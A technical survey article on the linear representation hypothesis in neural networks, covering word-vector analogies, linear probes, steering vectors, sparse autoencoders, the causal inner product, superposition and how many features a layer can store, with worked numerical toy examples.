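# The linear representation hypothesis and its extension to function-valued representations

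## Activations, directions and dictionaries

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an artificial neural network gives each concept its own direction in the space of its internal numbers, and combines concepts by adding vectors. A concept is a property of an input that can take values, such as "mentions a cat" or "the year is 1984". The hypothesis matters most to interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks do by studying their internal workings, because many of the field's common tools only add vectors and take dot products. If a concept is not represented as a single direction, those tools will miss part of it.

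### Reading a value from an activation

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. This new list is the layer's activation for that input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each layer computes one activation per token. In a large model, each activation has thousands of entries. An activation with *d* entries is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

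A direction is a vector with its length ignored. How far an activation reaches along a direction is given by its dot product with a vector of length 1 that points that way, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use "furriness" as their example. If an activation reaches far along the furriness direction, the model is treating the input as strongly involving fur. They add that for a concept that does not come in degrees, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a larger value means that the concept is more salient for predicting the next token.

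Take an imaginary layer with only two numbers per input. Let the direction for "mentions a cat" be *c* = (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "is in French" be *f* = (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they stand at right angles. A text with a cat value of 2 and a French value of 1 produces the activation

2*c* + 1*f* = (1.2 + 0.8, 1.6 − 0.6) = (2, 1).

The dot product of (2, 1) with *c* is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and with *f* it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the dot products recover both values exactly.

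When directions overlap, the dot product with a concept's own direction can give the wrong value. If the French direction is changed to *f* = (1, 0), the same text produces *h* = (2.2, 1.6). The dot product with *c* is now 1.32 + 1.28 = 2.6 instead of 2, because it includes part of the French value. The dot product with *p* = (0, 1.25) is still 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, because *p* is at right angles to *f* and the French value adds nothing to the result. The vector that writes a concept into an activation (the representation vector, here *c*) therefore need not equal the vector that reads it out (the probe vector, here *p*).

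The term "linear" can refer to two claims, which are often conflated in the later debate. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept. Linear accessibility is the weaker claim that one dot product recovers a concept's value from the activation. Suppose a layer turns the value *t* into the activation (*t*, *t*²), so that 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The dot product with (1, 0) returns *t*, but the activations lie on a curve, so no fixed vector multiplied by *t* produces them.

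Representing some concepts may require a subspace larger than a line. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen vectors. One nonzero vector gives a line through the origin, and two that don't lie on the same line give a plane. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for whatever in the activations represents a concept. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about whether a feature is a direction, a shape inside a subspace, or something else.

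### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea is older than today's language models. Earlier systems learned one fixed vector, called a word embedding, for each word in a vocabulary. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found that differences between these vectors corresponded to differences in meaning. For example, king minus queen was close to man minus woman. If every male–female pair differs by roughly the same vector, that vector is a gender direction. Mikolov and three other co-workers repeated the result in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) and built a larger set of analogy questions to measure how common these regularities were.

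The test answers a question of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" by computing *b* − *a* + *c* and picking the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. The search excludes *a*, *b* and *c*. This exclusion raises scores more than it might appear to, because when *a* and *b* have similar vectors, the sum stays close to *c*, and *c* would often be the answer if it were allowed.

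Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) designed *GloVe* to give word vectors this property. They first counted how often words occur near each other. In their corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". The ratio was 0.085 for "gas" and 1.36 for "water", which is related to both. They then fitted the vectors so that the dot product of a word with a context word approximates the logarithm of such a probability, up to constants for each word. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the vector ice − steam should have a dot product of about 2.2 with "solid" and about −2.5 with "gas". Offsets in GloVe therefore carry meaning at least partly by design. With 300 dimensions and 42 billion tokens of training text, the vectors answered 75% of 19,544 analogy questions correctly.

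Accuracy fell well below that figure on a broader set of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that more than half of the semantic questions in the early test concerned countries and their capitals. Their Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe models they trained scored 80.4% on the early test and 28.5% on BATS. Inflections such as student–students were comparatively easy. Word formation was much harder, with accuracy reaching 20% on only three of ten relations, and scores were also low on synonyms and part–whole relations. The best of their count-based models scored 77% on capitals and 0% on pairs like life–lifeless.

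This drop is not clear evidence against linear structure, because a flawed test can also make an analogy fail. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, showed that a better search recovers relations that the simple offset misses. The offset for a single pair such as man–woman also reflects quirks of those two words, and averaging the offset over several pairs improved accuracy. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, also judged the standard test flawed but found, with two replacement measures, that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. The word-vector evidence therefore supports directions for some relations in some embeddings, but it does not show that every relation has one.

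The modern form of the claim dates from 2022, when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that neural networks in general represent features of their input as directions in activation space. They split the proposal into two parts. Decomposability means that an activation breaks down into parts one can understand independently of each other, and linearity means that each part has a direction. If concepts 1, 2 and so on have the values *x*₁, *x*₂, … and the directions *W*₁, *W*₂, …, the activation is

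*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. The computation that turns a text into a value for "mentions a cat" can span many layers and be arbitrarily nonlinear. There can also be more directions than dimensions, as long as the directions overlap only slightly. This is called superposition.

The term "linear representation hypothesis" caught on quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers using the exact term and found 2 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. They found three earlier papers, all on other subjects; the oldest, from 1976, dealt with how people picture numbers along a mental line. Many of the recent papers cite the hypothesis as a reason for using linear methods but do not test it.

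### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

The simplest of those methods is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train to predict a concept's value from activations. They collect inputs for which the value is known, record the activations *h*, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* best approximates the known value. For a yes-or-no concept, another function converts the result into a probability.

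A probe's vector depends on the examples used to train it. In the two-number layer with overlapping directions, a mix of French and English examples gives the correct vector *p* = (0, 1.25). If all the examples are English, every activation lies along *c*, and *c* itself fits them perfectly. That probe will read 2.6 instead of 2 on the French text above. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation; later layers may never use it.

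In steering, researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe how the model's behaviour changes. They replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and the number *α* sets the strength. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations for inputs that have the concept and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where *v* is the difference in activations between prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Intervening along this vector can strongly change how often the model refuses.

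In the toy layer, a vector that reads one concept perfectly can also change another concept's reading when it is added to the activation. Adding 3*c* to *h* = (2.2, 1.6) gives (4, 4), which raises the cat reading from 2 to 1.25 × 4 = 5. The French reading, taken with the probe vector (1, −0.75), stays at 4 − 3 = 1. Adding 3*p* instead, where *p* is the probe vector for cat, gives (2.2, 5.35). This raises the cat reading to about 6.7 but lowers the French reading from 1 to about −1.8.

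Both methods require someone to name the concept in advance, which dictionary learning tries to avoid. A dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, used to reconstruct data. The list of weights on the atoms is a sparse code if nearly all of the weights are zero. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation is approximately a sparse weighted sum of atoms from a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions and little redundancy among them. Finding the concepts then means finding the dictionary and the codes from activations alone.

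Classical methods search for the best code separately for each activation, which is too slow given how many activations a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary and computes each code in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that this faster method may produce a worse code than a full search would.

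Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a standard version, which has an encoder, a decoder and a loss. The encoder computes the weight *zᵢ* for each atom:

*zᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* and *bᵢ* are learned numbers, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the atoms *dᵢ* and a constant vector *b*₀:

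*ĥ* = *b*₀ + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₙdₙ*

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *z*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *zₙ*‖*dₙ*‖)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes nonzero weights, with a strength *λ* that the researcher sets, and so pushes most weights to zero. It includes the atoms' lengths ‖*dᵢ*‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without setting more weights to zero, by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms to match.

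For a worked case, give the toy layer three atoms: *d*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) for cats, *d*₂ = (1, 0) for French, and *d*₃ = (−0.8, −0.6) for, say, "contains a date". Let the encoder vectors be (0, 1.25), (1, −0.75) and (−0.8, −0.6), with all constants zero. For *h* = (2.2, 1.6) the encoder's three dot products are 2, 1 and −2.72, and ReLU turns the last into 0. The code is (2, 1, 0), and the decoder returns

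2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6).

Two atoms have rebuilt the activation exactly. The error is zero, and since each atom has length 1, the loss is 3*λ*.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the atoms never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. One of the active atoms responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Holding that atom's weight at ten times its normal maximum steered the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz recount that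 when asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

Results like this one explain the appeal of treating each concept as a fixed direction and an activation as a sum of such directions. On a rival view, some concepts, such as the days of the week, form circles or other curved shapes within a subspace. Other work treats relations, such as that between a country and its capital, as linear maps, which are matrices that turn the vector for one thing into the vector for the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) proposes the functional representation hypothesis, which says that a concept is a function over a domain, such as the area of an image, and that its code records both whether and where the concept appears. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is badly posed as it stands, because it can be true or false only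 for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset.

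## The case that concepts are directions

### The argument from architecture

The simplest reason to expect concepts to be directions is that a single unit in the next layer can then obtain a concept's value in one step. The unit takes the dot product of its weights and the previous layer's outputs, then adds a constant. In the toy layer with overlapping directions, a unit with weights (0, 1.25) outputs the cat value whatever the French value is.

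A concept that no dot product can recover takes more computation to read. Take a network that predicts moves in Othello, a board game in which black and white normally alternate. Suppose its activation has two numbers for an occupied square. The first is 1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The stone is then black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no dot product with these two numbers separates black from white.

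No single unit can separate the two colours. The two black points add up to zero, as do the two white points, so the unit's sums for either pair add up to twice its constant. The sums therefore cannot both be positive for black and both be negative for white. Two units together can separate the colours, because ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂) + ReLU(−*h*₁ − *h*₂) equals 2 for black and 0 for white, but the network then needs another layer to add their outputs.

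An experiment on a real network found a similar gap. In 2023, according to Lee and colleagues, Neel Nanda and two co-authors trained linear probes on a seven-layer language model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black versus white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "mine" versus "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. The first probes scored low because they tested for the wrong concept. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts moves has more use for whose stone it is than for its colour.

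The architectural argument is limited because a network with layers to spare can take an extra step, and the argument doesn't require a direction for a concept that later layers never use. Lee and colleagues trace the idea that networks tend to retrieve information "cheaply" to a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, and consider the idea largely speculative.

### Word pairs and the causal inner product

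The most exact statement of the view comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, where the text so far, *x*, has become a vector *λ*(*x*). Each word *y* in the vocabulary also has a vector *γ*(*y*), its unembedding. The model gives each possible next word the probability

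P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(*λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*y*)).

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything one can change in the output without changing the rest. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For example, king–queen and man–woman are pairs for gender. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and English–French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

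"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. In the subspace version, word pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", all have differences that lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear probe gives the probability of the concept's value. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

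The first version leads to the second in one line. The normalizing constant is the same for every word, so it cancels when two probabilities are compared:

log P(queen | *x*) − log P(king | *x*) = *λ*(*x*) · (*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)).

If every gender pair differs by a positive multiple of one vector *p*, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of *λ*(*x*) · *p* for every pair. The vector *p* is then a probe vector for gender.

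Intervention uses a second vector, the representation vector *v*, for which *v* · *p* is positive and *v* · *p*′ is zero for the probe vector *p*′ of every separable concept. Adding *v* to *λ*(*x*) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

Relating the two vectors requires a way to measure angles, and training does not supply one. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix *A*, and every *λ*(*x*) by the transpose of *A*'s inverse, preserves the dot products between the two kinds of vector and the model's predictions, but it can change the angles among the unembeddings. Whether two concepts look similar can therefore depend on the arbitrary choice of *A*. For a related reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations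 are treated as the same.

Park and colleagues choose the angles so that separable concepts stand at right angles. An inner product is a rule that generalizes the dot product, and they call one with this property a causal inner product. To find one they add an assumption: if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. This leaves a whole class of inner products, and they have no principle for choosing among them. They use the simplest:

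⟨*u*, *w*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *w*

Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. With this choice, the representation vector is *v* = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹*p*, where *p* is the probe vector. Pairs of words are therefore enough to build both a probe and a steering vector.

To illustrate, suppose the toy layer is the last layer of a model with four words: "cat" at (−1, 2), "chat" at (1, 0.5), "dog" at (−1, −0.5) and "chien" at (1, −2). Cat minus dog and chat minus chien both equal (0, 2.5), which is parallel to the cat probe vector (0, 1.25). Chat minus cat and chien minus dog both equal (2, −1.5), which is parallel to the French probe vector (1, −0.75). The covariance matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and its inverse has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the inverse by the two probe vectors gives (0.6,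 0.8) and (1, 0), which are the toy layer's cat and French directions. The ordinary dot product of the probe vectors is about −0.94, but their causal inner product is 0.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 27 concepts: 22 from the BATS analogy questions, four pairs of languages, and common versus uncommon words. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs, then measured how far the difference between the held-out pair's vectors extended along that direction. As a baseline, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's own pairs aligned with its direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, a type of relation on which word vectors had also scored poorly.

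The directions also worked as probes and steering vectors. The French–Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector put "Queen" first, and tripling that multiple pushed "king" out of the top five.

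The method needs a concept that single words can express. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no word pair captures truthfulness. Even king–queen is ambiguous, since it is also a pair of playing cards and a change from a *k*-word to a *q*-word. They replace word pairs with contrasting prompts, scale each difference in activation to a standard length, and average the results.

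### Whether random concepts look the same

Park and colleagues also found that most of their concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of concepts would give the same result.

Using this inner product amounts to whitening, which stretches the space until the unembeddings spread equally in every direction. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could put all the word vectors at exact right angles. Real vocabularies are much larger, but unrelated vectors should still be nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in *d* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model whose space has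 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

A later prediction is less likely to hold for random vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and represented each one as a vector with a definite length. They proved that the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference mammal − animal, because moving from animals in general to mammals should not change how strongly the output is about an animal.

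For two unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the same calculation gives a cosine of −1/√2, or about −0.71, instead of 0. The authors tested Gemma and LLaMA-3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories, and used shuffled vectors for comparison. High dimension alone does not produce the predicted 0, which answers part of the objection.

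However, the overlap between a category and its subcategories can produce the predicted right angle. Suppose that whitening has made six word vectors, *a* to *f*, perpendicular to each other and given each a length of 1, and let a category's vector be the average of its words' vectors. Golechha and colleagues invent a category "blegg" that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, with a subcategory "lant" that contains only *a*. The blegg vector is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3. Its dot product with the lant vector minus the blegg vector is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the two are at right angles even though the category is meaningless.

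Golechha and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2B support this. They made five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, such as toasters and penguins, and found the same geometry as for animals. The geometry remained when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Shuffled vectors are therefore too easy a comparison. A fair comparison has to keep the overlap between categories and scramble only their meaning, as the categories of unrelated things do.

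Other evidence suggests that some hierarchical structure is real but has a simpler cause. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) note that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that word vectors fitted to these co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In their example, one axis splits plants from animals, and the next two split flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Random vectors would not reproduce the tree in this way, but the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce it.

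The right angle also does not appear everywhere. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested the prediction on mathematical concepts such as groups and rings, which he defined by collections of texts instead of single words. The prediction failed even when he estimated the vectors with Park and colleagues' own method.

The objection does not affect the rest of the LLaMA-2 evidence. High dimension makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular, so it cannot explain why the differences between pairs such as king–queen and man–woman point in similar directions, or why a direction computed from word pairs separates passages by language.

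### Why training might produce directions

Learning to predict the next token could lead a language model to represent concepts as directions, even though the task does not explicitly require it. A model that has learned the task perfectly gives "queen" and "king" their true odds in every context, so *λ*(*x*) · (*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)) equals the logarithm of those odds. Suppose that the context shifts the odds of "woman" against "man" in exactly the same way. Then *γ*(woman) − *γ*(man) has the same dot product with every *λ*(*x*) as *γ*(queen) − *γ*(king) does. If the context vectors span the space, the two differences must be equal, and gender has a direction. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that gender acts in the same way on both pairs.

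Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They model text as the product of hidden concepts and show that the next-token loss and the implicit bias of gradient descent together favour linear representations. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is biased in that it tends to settle on particular solutions among the many that fit the data equally well. The same bias can put independent concepts almost at right angles under the ordinary dot product. This would explain why ordinary angles are often meaningful in practice, even though the loss does not determine them.

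Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a more general result. In their model, hidden concepts with any pattern of causes among them generate both the context *x* and the next token. Let *ℓ*(*x*) be the list of log-probabilities, given *x*, of every possible combination of concept values. If the context and the next token together determine the concepts, a perfectly trained model satisfies

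*λ*(*x*) = *A* *ℓ*(*x*) + *b*

for a fixed matrix *A* and vector *b*. The proof sets the model's formula for the next-token probability equal to the true one and solves for *λ*(*x*). For this it needs enough tokens whose unembeddings differ in independent directions, which the authors consider a mild condition. When some doubt about the concepts remains, the equation holds approximately, under two further conditions on how much the probabilities of the concepts may vary from token to token.

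The theorem gives something weaker than one direction per concept. The log-probability of each combination of concept values enters the representation linearly, and ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Liu and colleagues also argue that concept directions, steering vectors and linear probes can all be understood through the matrix *A*.

These accounts describe a network after ideal training, whereas Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study the training itself in *How are linear representations learned?* They measure abstraction, which they define as the cosine of the angle between a concept's direction in one context and its direction in another, such as king − queen and man − woman. A value of 1 means the concept has the same direction in both contexts.

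Their basic case is a network with no nonlinear functions that learns from red and blue squares and circles. Shape has one direction among the red examples and another among the blue ones. The two differ only if the data contain an interaction, a component that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let *n*₁ be the strength of the interaction relative to that of shape in the inputs, and *n*₂ the same ratio in the targets that the network learns to produce. At the end of training, the abstraction of shape is

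*α* = (1 − √(*n*₁*n*₂)) / (1 + √(*n*₁*n*₂)).

If *n*₁ = 0.5 and *n*₂ = 0.08, for example, *α* is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either ratio is zero, *α* is 1. *n*₂ is zero for ordinary classification labels, but Yang and colleagues note that it may be sizeable in next-token prediction. Their theory therefore predicts that directions in language models line up only partly, which fits the imperfect alignment that Park and colleagues measured.

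Making the network deeper improves the final alignment if the targets have a weaker interaction than the inputs. Nonlinear functions tend to reduce alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, applying ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function cannot bring two positively aligned directions closer together.

They tested this on a small version of Gemma 4 with 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, and 80 word pairs for each. Removing one nonlinear function just before the measured activation improved alignment for all 18. Linear probes transferred to new examples at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The effect is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

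### Last-layer theory and middle-layer evidence

The theorems of Park, Jiang and Liu and their colleagues hold only at the last layer. All the theorems start from the formula that computes next-token probabilities from dot products with the unembeddings, and that formula doesn't apply to earlier activations. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from those intermediate layers. In their survey, Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle of a network and get worse toward the end. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through. In one study of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, probes and steering both worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. The counterexamples of nonlinear concepts that Lee and colleagues collected came most often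 from the last layer, where the theory is strongest.

Nobody has explained this mismatch. Yang and colleagues' theory covers hidden layers, but in their linear networks alignment changes steadily in one direction from the input to the last layer, so it cannot peak in the middle. The theorems and the experiments may concern different concepts. The theorems are about properties of the next word, such as its gender or language. The sentiment of a review affects many later words but rarely determines the next one, and by the last layer the network only has to rank candidates for the next token. The architectural argument also applies at every layer before the last, so it fits the middle-layer results better than the theorems do, but it is the least rigorous part of the case.

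The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known result from a middle layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there. For each feature they examined closely, they set out to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. To check the first claim, they had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well text that activated the feature fitted its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match).

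The steering result, in which the model described itself as the bridge, is strong evidence that this direction affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis in general, because Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge and three other features for being easy to interpret. A sparse autoencoder also represents every feature it finds as a direction, so its success with one concept does not show that another kind of description would do worse.

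*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the hypothesis to robots. It examines OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. The researchers recorded the model's last-layer activations in 788 situations, and in 404 of these they tried 32 short sequences of actions.

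Linear probes estimated the mugs' current positions fairly well, with *R*² (the share of variance explained) between 0.58 and 0.97. Predicting positions after the robot had moved was harder. For the two mugs' heights, an ordinary probe reached 0.64 and 0.62, while a probe whose vector depended on the planned actions reached 0.95 and 0.96. Nonlinear methods added little to the second probe's predictions of how the mugs would move.

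To steer the model, the researchers shifted its activation along a line and measured the effect on seven quantities, such as a mug's height or its distance from a plate. The quantity rose steadily along the line in 138 of 140 tests. But the direction changed from one situation to the next, so they had to compute a new one each time, using the part of the model that converts activations into actions. The direction taken from the probe alone achieved at most three quarters of the effect. For the white mug's height, it achieved about a sixth (2.1 millimetres against 12.9).

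## How many concepts a layer can hold

A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions could therefore keep at most 2,048 concepts fully separate, and a large language model seems to need far more. Roughly 12 million of the 34 million atoms in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary became active on their sample. If concepts are directions, many of them must overlap, and the network must be able to work despite the overlap.

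### Toy models of superposition

The idea of superposition is older than the name. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to studies of word embeddings from 2016 and 2018, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it was not new. Their contribution in 2022 was to demonstrate it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

Each network took in a list *x* of concept values. A value was 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into a shorter activation *h* = *Wx*, where the columns of the matrix *W* are the concepts' directions. It then rebuilt the list from the same directions:

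*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training minimized the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on the concepts that the researchers had marked as important.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the network stored more concepts as sparsity increased. When values were almost never zero, it put the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

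Overlapping directions cause interference, where an active concept changes the readings of other concepts. When five directions of length 1 form a pentagon, a single concept with value 1 produces a reading of 1 for itself, about 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU also removes the neighbours' readings, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

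Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out when this trade is worthwhile for a pair of opposite directions. Two yes-or-no concepts share one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. ReLU(*h*) gives the right value for the first concept and ReLU(−*h*) for the second, unless both are present, in which case *h* is 0 and both readings are wrong. If each concept is present independently with probability *p*, the total squared error averages 2*p*². Storing one concept and ignoring the other gives an average error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.01, the ReLU readouts explain 99% of each concept's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the concepts are.

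Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of an extra concept and found that the network switched abruptly between dropping it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the polygons would.

Some evidence of overlap in real models comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which treats each token in a model's vocabulary as a concept. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the tokens' output vectors have to overlap. In four families of open models, the average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The smallest possible overlap and the overlap of random vectors both fall at this rate, so the result doesn't show that training arranged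 the vectors carefully. The analysis also leaves out concepts that no single token expresses.

### Writing a concept and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, made the question exact by writing linear representation and linear accessibility as equations. Let *z* be the list of values that *m* concepts take for one input. Under linear representation, the activation is

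*f* = *Az*,

where the columns *a*₁, …, *aₘ* of the matrix *A* are the representation vectors. Linear accessibility means that there is also a matrix *B*, with the probe vectors *b*₁, …, *bₘ* as its columns, for which

*B*ᵀ*f* ≈ *z*.

Every concept's reading must be within a tolerance *ε* of its true value for every *z* with at most *k* nonzero values, all between −1 and 1.

The reading of concept *i* is the sum of *zⱼ*(*bᵢ* · *aⱼ*) over all concepts *j*. A probe vector should therefore have a dot product of about 1 with its own concept's representation vector and about 0 with all the others. Like the cat and French directions in the toy layer, the representation vectors do not have to be at right angles to each other, and they can even overlap heavily.

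For example, let the representation vectors be (5, 1) for "mentions a cat" and (5, −1) for "is happy". The angle between them is only about 23 degrees, but the probe vectors (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5), respectively, still separate the concepts. The cat probe has a dot product of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with the cat vector and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the happy vector.

Garg and colleagues prove that similar arrangements exist when concepts far outnumber dimensions. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per concept, and add the same long vector to every representation vector. They then add a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first one, to every probe vector. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while each concept's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still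 work because the added vectors have dot products near zero with each other and with the original vectors.

A network can represent unrelated concepts linearly, and linear probes can read them, without the concepts having orthogonal directions. Interference between two concepts depends on the dot product between one concept's probe vector and the other's representation vector, so overlapping steering vectors are not evidence of it. Park and colleagues make separable concepts orthogonal in their theory, but only by choosing an inner product for which this is true.

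Garg and colleagues show that orthogonality returns if no vector can be longer than 1. As the tolerance approaches zero, each concept's two vectors coincide, and the vectors of different concepts become perpendicular. Short vectors are also preferable in practice because long probe vectors amplify noise. Scaling the cat and happy vectors down to length 1 requires probe vectors of length 2.6, so random noise in the activation affects the readings 2.6 times as much as it would with perpendicular vectors.

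The distinction also clears up confusion about whether a feature's "true" direction is in a sparse autoencoder's encoder weights or its decoder weights. According to Garg and colleagues, a feature has both kinds of vector.

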